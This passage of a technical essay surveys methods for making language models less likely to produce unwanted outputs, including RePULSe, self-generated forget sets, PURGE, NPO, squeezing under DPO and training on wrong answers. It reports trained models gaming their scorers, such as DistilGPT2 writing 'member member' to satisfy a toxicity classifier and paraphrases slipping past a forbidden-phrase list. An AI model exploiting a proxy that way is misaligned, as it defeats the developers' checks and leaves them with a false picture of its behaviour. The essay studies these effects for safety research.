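The program lets the model produce whatever comes most easily and weakens the outputs that come up too often, which is very close to what Hopfield and colleagues did with their memory network. But counting replies shows that "i don't know" is common, not when it is the right answer. After training, one model gave an unrelated reply to a remark about long-haired animals: "i 've been in a very very good shape".

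### Faults too rare to sample

Counting works for common faults, but the outputs that developers most want to prevent are often rare. Suppose a fault appears in one answer out of 10,000. Finding one example takes 10,000 samples on average, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain none. Collecting 100 examples takes about a million samples, all of which the scorer has to judge, and that number rises as training makes the fault rarer. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service that answers a billion messages would produce the fault about 100,000 times.

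The usual way of training chatbots on feedback runs into the same problem. A reward model, which developers train on human preferences, gives each sampled answer s a number r(s), higher for better answers. In one of the simplest methods, called REINFORCE, each sample then contributes

(r(s) − b) ∇log p(s)

to the change in the weights, where b is the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Answers that score above b become more likely and those below it less likely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that this lowers a bad answer's probability directly only when the program happens to draw it. Otherwise the probability falls only as a side effect, because other answers gain or because the model generalises from similar bad ones.

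Generalisation can help a good deal. In preliminary tests of one method that relied on ordinary sampling, Zhao and colleagues reduced the worst outputs more by penalising a wider range of poor outputs than by penalising the worst alone. Poor outputs are easier to find, and they seem to resemble the worst ones enough for the training to carry over. This approach is not reliable for a fault that doesn't resemble any common ones.

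Another approach is to search for prompts that often trigger the fault, as He and Glass did and security testers still do. This gives plenty of examples, but a model can become safe on prompts written by a search program and remain slightly unsafe on the ones people send. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the prompts fixed and search for bad answers to them.

### Training a second model to produce bad answers

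Their method, RePULSe, starts by defining the answers it would ideally sample. For a given prompt, the target distribution is

σ(s) ∝ p(s) exp(−β r(s))

where p(s) is the probability that the current model gives answer s, and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor p(s) keeps the search relevant, since without it the target would concentrate on the worst strings imaginable, most of which the model would never write.

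Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward 2 and a bad answer with reward −5, and the model gives the bad one with probability 1 in 10,000 in ordinary sampling. The bad answer makes up 9.9% of samples from the target distribution when β = 1, and 99.2% when β = 2.

Nobody can sample from the target directly, because turning these products into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model, q, to imitate the target. It can start as a copy of the first model, and it keeps learning as the first model changes. Because q imitates the target imperfectly, the program corrects its samples with importance weights:

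w(s) = p(s) exp(−β r(s)) / q(s)

It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. If q produces the good and bad answers equally often and β is 1, a batch with one of each gives the good answer a weight of 0.90 and the bad answer 0.10, matching the target's proportions. The correction works only on answers drawn from q. If the program drew five answers from the original model instead, 99.95% of batches would contain no bad answer to weight.

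Each training step combines ordinary reinforcement learning with gradient ascent on the bad samples:

θ ← θ + η ( E_p[ (r(s) − b) ∇log p(s) ] − α E_σ[ ∇log p(s) ] )

The first average is over answers from the model being trained, and it keeps the model's usual answers good. The second is over the target distribution, and it lowers the probability of bad answers. α sets the balance between the two. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, since higher values damaged average performance too much and lower ones had little effect on bad outputs.

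With this target, training always makes some answers less likely. The weights in a batch add up to one, so even if every answer to a harmless question is good, the least good ones still get most of the penalty. RePULSe therefore depends on the reinforcement learning term to keep the model from drifting. Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that included only answers below a fixed reward, but it performed worse, probably because q learns nothing from a batch in which no answer is bad enough.

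An early version of the method compared each bad sample with the average of the other bad samples, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The model soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst, because those scored above the average. The final version lowers the probability of every sample from the target, whatever its rank.

Zhao and colleagues wanted q to cover many kinds of bad answer, so they trained it with a measure of error that penalises it for missing parts of the target. But with one simple way of reducing that error, q could get stuck on a single answer, because when all the samples for a prompt were identical, training made that answer even more likely. Kinouchi and Kinouchi expected the same runaway effect in a brain that strengthened whatever it reactivated. Zhao and colleagues adopted a method with a second term that cancels the update when all the samples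 are identical.

### Does the search pay for itself?

Zhao and colleagues first ran a test with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the total probability of bad ones instead of estimating it from samples. They gave DistilGPT2, a small older language model, the prompt "This man is a" and let it add at most two tokens. The reward came from a program that classifies text as toxic or not. They defined a bad output separately, as one containing any token from a short list of mostly swear words.

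Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then hardly at all, as expected when bad samples become rare. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same. This is good evidence that the shortage of bad samples had limited ordinary training.

The larger tests used two chat models and about 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary questions and requests for harmful help. Zhao and colleagues could not calculate P(bad) exactly here, so they read answers and chose a reward threshold below which most were egregiously bad.

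| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | about −7 to 7 | about −10 to 10 |
| An answer counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Test samples per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe has to draw samples from both models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation per step. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so the model trained with RePULSe received half as many updates. They plotted the share of bad answers against the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. RePULSe gave a better trade-off in both tests, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only among settings that made bad answers very rare. The advantage was larger when every method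 made the same number of updates.

The same comparison included a version that drew its bad samples from the model being trained instead of from q. That version did worse, so the gain did not come just from adding a penalty on low rewards. Models trained with RePULSe also appeared to resist deliberate attacks more often, but that test used only ten prompts.

These results are more encouraging for self-generated negatives than those of He and colleagues. This may be because RePULSe keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, but the two studies also differ in their models, faults and training methods.

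Rare bad answers are also hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues also reported the average result for the worst 0.01% of answers from the smaller model, a fraction they chose to match the cut-off at −5. At that rate, 50,000 test samples contain about five bad answers. They averaged over ten training runs, which helps, but a fault that occurs once in a million answers would usually not appear in the test.

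Zhao and colleagues report that halving the number of updates did little harm because the models had almost stopped improving. When they weakened the penalty on drift, the models kept improving for longer, and ordinary training with twice as many updates did better than RePULSe. They expect RePULSe to overtake it given enough computing time. They also expect the search to be harder with large models that already behave well, since q learns by finding bad answers and would find few at the start. They also warn that q is itself a model trained to behave badly. At this scale it is mostly harmless, but a capable version would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

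### Having the model write what it will unlearn

When the unwanted behaviour is a body of knowledge, a simpler way to get examples is to have the model write about the subject. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the subject's name. A model lists ten branches of the subject, then 20 points about each branch for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences form the forget set.

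In most of the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the textbooks and a smaller model unlearned them. Two of the unlearning methods disrupt the model's internal activity when it reads the forget set, and none of the methods applies gradient ascent to the text. In one test, the goal was to make Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, forget the Harry Potter novels. The model initially scored 76% on a multiple-choice quiz and 75% on school mathematics. Unlearning excerpts from the novels lowered these scores to 37% and 21%. Unlearning the synthetic textbook lowered the quiz score to 26%, about what guessing would give, but the mathematics score only fell to 73%.

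Generated text can therefore make a better forget set than the original source, the reverse of what He and colleagues found with insecure code. One possible reason is that a textbook states facts about the novels directly, while a page of a novel is mostly ordinary English that the model should keep. The advantage did not extend to biosecurity, where the same method applied to the same model reduced the score on hazardous questions from 71% to 28% with a forget set compiled by experts, but only to 49% with the textbook.

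Zhu and colleagues also tested unlearning on text that the model itself wrote. Mistral 7B's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbook. Variety in the text also seems to matter. When the researchers skipped the intermediate steps and asked for chapters directly, the text became more repetitive, and the results got worse for biosecurity and Harry Potter, though not for cybersecurity. Sampling a model many times with the same prompt is likely to produce similar repetition.

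Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the model's answers to build a list of forbidden phrases instead of a text to unlearn. To make a model forget Stephen King with their method, PURGE, they first ask it questions about him. GPT-4 extracts the names, titles and other details that identify him from the answers, and after a manual check the 50 most descriptive go on the list. During training, the model answers each question several times. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise.

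The training scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are clean, the clean ones get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight are clean, or none are, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

In the first experiments, on a model with 3.8 billion weights, PURGE lowered the average score on questions about the people to be forgotten from 52% to 42%. Scores on closely related facts hardly changed. A rival method trained against long passages that the model had written about each person, using about 22 times as much text. It lowered the score on the forgotten people to 26%, but also the score on related facts from 54% to 46%. Training against more self-generated text seems to produce more forgetting, but also more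 loss of related knowledge.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more informative reward would speed up training. It compares the original reward with two others. The first falls exponentially with the number of forbidden phrases. At the best setting, one phrase reduces the reward from 1 to 0.14, and a second reduces it to 0.02. The second reward weights each phrase by how closely it is connected to the target, using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so the name "Stephen King" lowers the reward more than a minor detail does.

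With the best PageRank version of the reward, the model forgot as much in 500 training steps as it did in 1,500 with the original reward. By the end of training, its scores on the forgotten material had fallen by about 40%, compared with 37% for the original reward. The exponential reward lowered them by only about 35%, so extra detail in a score does not always help.

Finer rewards mostly help at the start, when nearly every answer contains a forbidden phrase and some are worse than others. They help much less once violations are rare. If only 1% of answers still break the rule, 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and all three rewards give every answer in those groups full marks. PURGE would need something like Zhao and colleagues' second model to reduce violations much further.

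### Unsupported statements as a guide

Sometimes nobody knows what a model should forget. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the model's invented statements as clues to what it should forget. They suspect that when a model confidently states something without support, it may be drawing on something it learned wrongly or too strongly.

The program selects prompts where the model is uncertain how to begin its answer and a trusted collection of documents offers little evidence. It samples one answer to each prompt and examines it token by token. A second program judges whether the documents support the words around each token. The model also processes the same text several times with some randomness added, which shows how consistently it predicts that token. Tokens with little support and low consistency get a high score, and the program marks those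 that score above a limit.

It then traces the marked tokens to the internal units that contributed most to them. It adds an adjustable gate to each of these units and trains the gates, rather than the model's weights, to make the marked tokens less likely. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on other text close to what they were.

Penalising a whole answer also penalises the harmless words in it, which marking single tokens avoids. When He and Glass lowered the probability of complete insults, they had to exempt words such as "you" and "are", because the training was making those words less likely everywhere. In the answer Chen and colleagues' model gave about Southampton commuters, a token-level scorer could mark only the invented percentages.

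Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about invented authors and must then forget some of them. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, their method scored 0.72 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, and the best alternative scored 0.64. At 10%, the scores were 0.77 and 0.75. The benchmark may suit this method unusually well, because ordinary reference documents would not support facts about invented people.

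The model's errors are at most a clue to what it should forget. It may make a false statement because it lacks knowledge, in which case it needs a correction, or because the search failed to find the right document. Zhang and colleagues make this point and add that choosing accurate information for removal requires another signal, such as a policy.

### When the scorer is wrong

All of these methods look for bad outputs using a proxy that a program can check, and the proxies fail in different ways.

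| Scorer | Bad outputs it can miss | Acceptable outputs it can penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Count of repeated replies (He and Glass) | Any rare fault | "I don't know" when the model doesn't know |
| Reward model (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful answers in a style it rates highly | Clumsy or irrelevant answers |
| Name of a subject (Zhu and colleagues) | Knowledge that the textbook leaves out | Harmless knowledge in the same subject |
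| List of 50 phrases (Zaradoukas and colleagues) | Paraphrases | True statements about related people and works |
| Comparison with documents (Zhang and colleagues) | Accurate instructions for doing harm | Correct statements that the documents lack |

Training can push a model towards bad outputs that the scorer misses, because they are an easy way to get a good score. In the toy test by Zhao and colleagues, with no penalty for drifting from the original model, DistilGPT2 typically completed "This man is a" with "member member" or "contributor contributor". The toxicity classifier gave these good scores, and P(bad), as defined in the test, was very low. With a strong penalty on drift, the completions included "good man" and "college professor". The penalty compensated for the scorer's flaw by keeping the model close to ordinary English.

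PURGE has a similar loophole. A model can describe Stephen King as the novelist who wrote about a haunted hotel and still receive the full reward if none of those words are on the list. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't capture paraphrases beyond the listed phrases and that the model may retain the knowledge.

Wrongly flagging good answers becomes a bigger problem as the fault becomes rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a scorer that catches every bad answer but also flags 1% of the good ones will flag about 101 answers in 10,000, about 100 of them good. Training on the flagged answers would mostly teach the model to avoid good answers.

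A second model like q reduces this problem by producing more bad answers. If half of its outputs are bad, 99% of the answers the same scorer flags are bad. But q learns from the scorer too, so it also learns to produce answers that the scorer wrongly rates as bad. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the q that Zhao and colleagues trained from Llama wrote about dehydration and then listed metals in urine. An answer like that is useless but hardly dangerous, so making it less likely does little for safety.

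Crick and Mitchison's procedure has no scorer, so it cannot make these mistakes. It works only if the unwanted patterns are the easiest to evoke. Of the methods here, only He and Glass's treatment of repeated replies depends on a similar condition, and it worked because "i don't know" was the easiest thing for those models to write.

RePULSe multiplies p(s) by exp(−β r(s)), which brings out answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. Crick and Mitchison similarly thought that extra excitation might bring out hidden patterns in the sleeping brain. That excitation would bring out good and bad patterns alike, whereas RePULSe uses the reward model to look for rare answers with low rewards.

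## What happens when an output is pushed down

When training makes a bad output less likely, the probability that output loses must go to other outputs. The developer usually doesn't choose which ones. That depends on the model's existing probabilities and on the loss function, and the effects can be surprising even when the model has only four words to choose from.

### Where the probability goes

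Suppose a model has just written "You are" and is choosing between "right", "wrong", "late" and "stupid" as the next word. Gradient ascent on one of them, y, changes the score of every word i:

z_i ← z_i + η ( p(i) − [i = y] )

Here [i = y] is 1 for the word whose probability training is lowering and 0 for the rest. With a step size η of 1, lowering "stupid" subtracts 0.99 from its score and adds 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 to the scores of the other three words. The softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities.

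| | "right" | "wrong" | "late" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After lowering "stupid" | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After lowering "wrong" | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| After lowering "right" | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

Lowering "stupid" reduced its probability by less than 0.01, yet the probability of "right" rose by 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from "wrong" and "late", which nobody was trying to change. They lost probability even though their scores rose, because the score of "right" rose much more. Lowering "right" had a milder effect, since all three other words gained probability.

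For small steps there is a simple test of whether another word gains. Word i becomes more likely if

p(i) > Σ_j p(j)² − p(y)

The sum of squares is about 0.54 here. If training lowers "stupid", another word becomes more likely only if its probability is above 0.53, and only "right" meets that threshold. If training lowers "right", the threshold is below zero, so every other word becomes more likely. The threshold is highest when the model strongly favours one word and the word that training lowers was already unlikely.

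Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple softmax classifier, gradient ascent always lowers the option it is applied to and raises the most likely of the others. They also simulated a choice between 50 options. When all 50 were about equally likely, the probability taken from one spread evenly over the rest. When the model favoured a handful of options, lowering the top one mostly raised the other favourites. Lowering an option with a probability of about 0.00001 made the top option much more likely and reduced everything else, including the other favourites.

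This is an argument for on-policy negatives. A program that samples from the model will draw "right" 70 times as often as "stupid", so it mostly lowers words whose probability can spread across other words. The protection is only partial, because the model would write "wrong" one time in five, and lowering it still squeezes probability into "right". A scorer also changes which outputs are lowered, since it may accept all the common ones and flag only rare ones. RePULSe searches for rare bad answers, and squeezing may be one reason only a small weight on its gradient ascent term worked well.

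Squeezing does no harm if the most likely output is a good one. But if the most likely word after "You are" were a different insult, lowering the probability of "stupid" would make the model more abusive.

### Squeezing in real training runs

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on pairs of answers. DPO's loss has the same form as the loss in self-play fine-tuning, but a preferred answer replaces the dataset's answer and a rejected answer replaces the model's own. In the usual version of DPO, both answers come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign both a low probability.

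They trained models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of answers. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of both answers in the pair, answers to other questions and strings of random words. DPO made all of these less likely, along with the preferred answers.

The missing probability had gone to the model's top choices. At each position in the preferred answer, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model rated highest. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training, since repetition is common when a model strongly favours its top choices. If so, pushing outputs down can cause the fault that Crick and Mitchison called obsession and hoped reverse learning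 would cure.

To remedy this, the researchers added a step before DPO. They fine-tuned a model with 1.8 billion weights on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. At first this made the model slightly worse, and it won about 47% of comparisons with a normally trained model. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This is better evidence than the falling curves alone, because changing the supposed cause improved the result. But the extra fine-tuning also exposed the model to more text, which may have helped for other reasons.

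Ren and Sutherland did not track probabilities during on-policy DPO, because the answers change from round to round. Their case for on-policy negatives therefore rests on the softmax analysis and on other researchers' finding that on-policy versions perform better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also attributes the problem to negatives that already have low probability under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to on-policy reinforcement learning and develops a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update, since even an answer sampled from the model can contain a few very unlikely tokens.

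### When the preferred answer falls too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2025) studied the fall in the preferred answer's probability and called it likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats likelihood displacement as another name for squeezing, but the four-word example shows that a pair of answers adds a complication.

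Suppose "late" is the preferred word and "wrong" the rejected one. The step that raises "late" also lowers every word's score in proportion to its probability, and the step that lowers "wrong" also raises every word's score in the same way. These side effects cancel when both steps have the same strength. The score of "late" then rises by 1, the score of "wrong" falls by 1, and the other two scores stay the same. The probability of "late" rises from 0.09 to 0.24, and the probability of "right" hardly changes.

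In this example, two single-word answers to the same text don't produce displacement. Longer answers can, because once they diverge, the model predicts each later token from different text and the side effects no longer cancel. The answers also share the model's weights, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. According to Ren and Sutherland, Razin and colleagues' explanation includes how similar the answers are in the model's internal activity. Ren and Sutherland think the two accounts are compatible but that nobody has yet combined them.

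Because of displacement, supplying a good answer alongside each bad one during unlearning does not guarantee that the good answer will become more likely. Partial model collapse avoids this problem by training on chosen samples instead of lowering the probability of bad ones.

### Losses that ease off

Plain gradient ascent pushes an output down harder the rarer it already is. Each step lowers the word's score by η(1 − p), which is 0.30 for "right" and 0.99 for "stupid".

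Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent to make a chat model with 7 billion weights forget 1% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They compared its outputs with those of a model that had never seen those authors. The outputs were most alike after six steps and then quickly diverged. The treated model's general performance also collapsed, and it ended up writing gibberish. As with over-unlearning in a Hopfield network, they would have had to stop at the right moment, and they found no pattern in when that was.

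An older loss already avoids the problem. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. It minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. In one version, the unwanted tokens were words that had already appeared in the passage. In another, the model continued a passage and training penalised the phrases repeated in its own continuation. The models repeated themselves much less, and human judges preferred their text to that of ordinary models using the popular fixes of the time.

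Zhang and colleagues took a different approach with negative preference optimization (NPO), which is DPO without the preferred answer. For an answer that had probability p₀ before unlearning and has probability p now, the loss is

L = (2/β) log( 1 + (p/p₀)^β )

The NPO loss also cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer's probability p falls below its initial value p₀. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the drift slows but never stops.

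How soon the push fades depends on β. If training halves the probability of every token in a 20-token answer, the whole answer becomes about a million times less likely. By then, the push has almost vanished with β = 1, but it is still at 40% of its original strength with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, argue that NPO's fixed starting point, p₀, becomes a poor guide as the model changes, and that outputs that were very likely at the start need a stronger push than NPO gives them. Their loss depends instead on the current probability of each token. When its setting β is 1, it multiplies the gradient ascent step by p and has the same value as the unlikelihood loss, although the two losses have slightly different gradients.

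The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a single token, compared with gradient ascent.

| Loss | Strength of push | Token starts at 0.70 | Token starts at 0.01 | Token has fallen from 0.70 to 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 2p/(p + p₀) | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Self-calibrated, β = 1 | p | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

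NPO prevents a runaway later on, but its first step against "stupid" is identical to gradient ascent's and causes the same squeezing. Unlikelihood training and the self-calibrated loss would barely lower the word's probability. That protects the other words, but it doesn't much help a developer who needs to make a rare and dangerous output even rarer.

NPO worked much better than gradient ascent on TOFU. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO met Zhang and colleagues' standard for forgetting, which was a p-value above 0.05. Meeting it means only that a statistical test found no clear difference from a model that had never seen those authors. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on a retain set met the standard while keeping most of the model's general ability. Giving the retain set more weight even let the model forget 90% of the authors.

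Putting more weight on the retain set improved both forgetting and general performance, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues think the retain set preserves the style of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The treated model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent but wrong sentences. This counts as success on the benchmark, because a model that never knew the authors would also guess, but it would be a poor outcome for a developer trying to reduce invented facts.

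Another way to control the push is to cap it. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) wanted models that carry out tasks to stop following particular sequences of actions. In one example, an agent has learned to run a microwave needlessly while putting an alarm clock on a desk. Running a microwave is often harmless, so they lower the probability of the whole sequence rather than the single action.

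Shi and Wang's method adds the unwanted sequence to a group of the model's own attempts and gives it a slightly lower reward than the worst of them. If four attempts each get a reward of 10 and the unwanted sequence gets 9.9, ordinary group scoring gives each attempt +0.5 and the unwanted sequence −2. The attempts score above zero only because they are grouped with something worse. Shi and Wang instead calculate the group's average from the real attempts alone and limit the penalty, so the attempts score 0 and the unwanted sequence −0.1. In simulated housework and online shopping, their method balanced forgetting and task success better than methods designed to remove knowledge.

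### Training on wrong answers alone

Despite the need for these precautions, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that negatives can be useful in more than small doses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on its own attempts at 7,500 competition problems, using a program to check each final answer. One version of the training used only the correct attempts, making them more likely, and another used only the wrong attempts, making them less likely.

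They then gave the models new problems and measured the percentage solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, using PPO, a standard method | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct attempts at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

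Penalising mistakes without rewarding correct attempts gave almost all the benefit of full reinforcement learning. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions. Training on correct attempts alone made the model concentrate on solutions it had already found, so it stopped solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally. On a harder test, the 2025 AIME, the model trained on mistakes alone solved 53.3% of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% before training, a difference of only two problems.

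Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same equation that Ren and Sutherland use to explain squeezing. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Ren and Sutherland see a danger that the most likely token will absorb all the freed probability, while Zhu and colleagues think the effect is useful because the probability goes to alternatives that are already plausible under the model. Both can be right, since the outcome depends on which tokens training lowers. The wrong attempts were on-policy, so most of their tokens already had high probability, and the model's output stayed nearly as varied as before training.

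In their analysis, the push on a token is proportional to its probability, as in the self-calibrated loss. But the loss they used in training divides by that probability before the update, which roughly cancels this factor. In practice, training is protected against squeezing because unlikely tokens rarely appear in the samples.

Before any training, the model could also solve 96.9% of the problems within 256 attempts, so it nearly always gave some probability to a correct solution that training could make more likely. The same approach might make a chatbot less abusive if most of its other likely replies are civil, but it would do much less for a model whose likely replies are all bad. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Checking a final number is also much easier than judging whether a reply is harmful.

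Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on mistakes alone, but not when correct attempts were included at a tenth of the weight. Using fresh samples weakens the push as mistakes become rarer, but apparently not by enough to keep the model stable indefinitely.

### Learning With Forgetting

Hopfield and colleagues used unlearning to improve a network's memory, not to remove offensive content. The language-model experiment closest to theirs in purpose is probably Learning With Forgetting, which Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*. They tested whether a model learns a new task better if it forgets some of what it already knows. They were inspired by research on active forgetting in the brain, not by Crick and Mitchison's theory.

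Jiang and colleagues used five sets of questions, on school mathematics, elementary science, the sentiment of sentences, dentistry and psychology. One set was the task to learn, and one or more of the others were tasks to forget. Since the model's original training data was not available, they asked the model questions from the tasks to forget and kept its answers without checking whether they were right.

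They generated these answers by always taking the model's most probable token. Lowering such a token is like lowering "right" in the four-word example, so these negatives should cause little squeezing at first. They don't give this as a reason for generating the answers that way, so it was probably a lucky side effect.

The next step was to choose the answers that conflicted most with the new task. They first trained a copy of the model on the new task to find out where its weights would end up. Then they gave each answer x a score:

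FC(x) = ½ Σ_i F_i ( θ_i − α ∂L(x)/∂θ_i − θ*_i )²

The sum runs over all the weights. θ_i is a weight's current value, θ*_i is its value in the copy, and the middle term is the change that one training step on x would make. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how much the weight matters for the new task. A high score means that learning x would leave important weights far from the values that suit the new task.

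Suppose an important weight, with F = 1, needs to move from 0 to 1. The weight adds ½ × 1.1², or 0.605, to the score of an answer that would move it to −0.1, and 0.405 to the score of one that would move it to 0.1. If F were 0.01, both amounts would be a hundred times smaller. The score therefore measures how much an answer conflicts with the new task and doesn't show whether the answer is false or harmful. Calculating it for every answer takes about as much computation as an extra pass of training on those answers.

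Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the new task and unlearned one high-scoring answer for every seven learning examples. The loss for each such group was

L = Σ L(seven learning examples) − β L(one answer to unlearn)

with β set to 0.05 or 0.1. The unlearning was ordinary gradient ascent, and training ended after a single pass through the data.

With a Llama model of about 1 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 39.12% across the five tasks. Adding unlearning of answers from all four other tasks raised the average to 40.91%. Every task improved, and psychology improved the most, from 46.42% to 50.10%. When the answers came from only one other task, 18 of the 20 pairings helped. Forgetting dentistry while learning mathematics helped the most, raising accuracy by about 10% of its original value. The other two pairings, forgetting science or psychology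 while learning dentistry, lowered accuracy by more than 4%.

The timing of the unlearning mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues did all of it before the new training began, accuracy on the science questions fell by 73.9% in relative terms, presumably because the unlearning had damaged knowledge that the new task needed. Scattering the same number of unlearning steps at random through the training was also worse than spacing them evenly, and turned a 5.5% gain on the science questions into a 10.1% loss. Random placement sometimes puts several unlearning steps close together, which may do real damage, but such a large effect from a small change in timing could also mean that accuracy varies a lot from run to run. In either case, an average gain of less than two points calls for some caution.

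Choosing answers by their conflict score seemed to help. When Jiang and colleagues unlearned the lowest-scoring answers instead, the average gain was smaller and the results varied more, with some severe drops. The method also improved average results on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and on a small Qwen model, where the gains were under 2% on every task. It made little difference to translation. When the tasks were mathematics in two languages other than English, forgetting one while learning the other usually did harm.

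Forgetting also had side effects. In about half of the pairings, accuracy on the forgotten task fell almost to zero, and the model's answers to those questions usually became less varied. Some of the apparent forgetting was superficial. After learning mathematics and forgetting multiple-choice science, the model answered a multiple-choice question on dentistry with a coherent explanation but ended with "(6 - 2 - 2) = 2" instead of a letter. It had lost the answer format, so the scoring program marked it wrong. Performance could also fall on tasks that were neither learned nor forgotten, by up to 17% among the multiple-choice tasks.

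### How much to unlearn

Learning With Forgetting uses far less unlearning than a Hopfield network needs. It unlearns one answer for every seven examples it learns, at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, so the total weight on unlearning is about 0.7% to 1.4% of the weight on learning. In the 1983 simulation, about 200 dreams added up to two patterns' worth of unlearning for five stored memories, or 40%. Daydreaming gives learning and unlearning equal weight. The comparison is rough, because examples given the same weight can change a language model by very different amounts, but the gap is very large.

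Small steps help in a language model, as they do in a Hopfield network, because they limit the damage each update does to other text that relies on the same weights. Hopfield and colleagues stored all the memories first and unlearned afterwards, whereas Jiang and colleagues got their best results by alternating learning and unlearning. In that respect their method is closer to daydreaming.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, gave mistakes ten times the weight of correct attempts in their most successful version. This probably worked because they kept drawing new samples, so a mistake dropped out of the training data once the model stopped making it. Jiang and colleagues collected their answers once, before training began, so gradient ascent would have kept lowering the answers' probability long after the model had stopped giving them. A low weight and a single pass keep the total push small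 when the set of negatives is fixed.

The same difference may help explain why gradient ascent on harmful answers failed for He and colleagues, who also collected the answers before treatment. As those answers became unlikely, further ascent could have shifted probability to other outputs that were still likely, including other harmful answers. He and colleagues did not measure where the probability went, so this is a guess. Repeating the experiment with fresh samples at every step, or with a loss that fades, could test it.

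## Training on chosen samples instead of punishing bad ones

A developer who samples ten answers and finds three abusive can train the model on the other seven instead of training it against those three. If training makes some answers more likely, others must become less likely. This approach needs only the ordinary training step, which cannot push the loss up without limit as gradient ascent can.

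### Two routes to the same average step

With fresh samples, the two approaches are closer than they look. The average push from all of a model's own samples is zero. Splitting that sum into accepted and rejected outputs gives

Σ_{x accepted} p(x) ∇log p(x) = − Σ_{x rejected} p(x) ∇log p(x)

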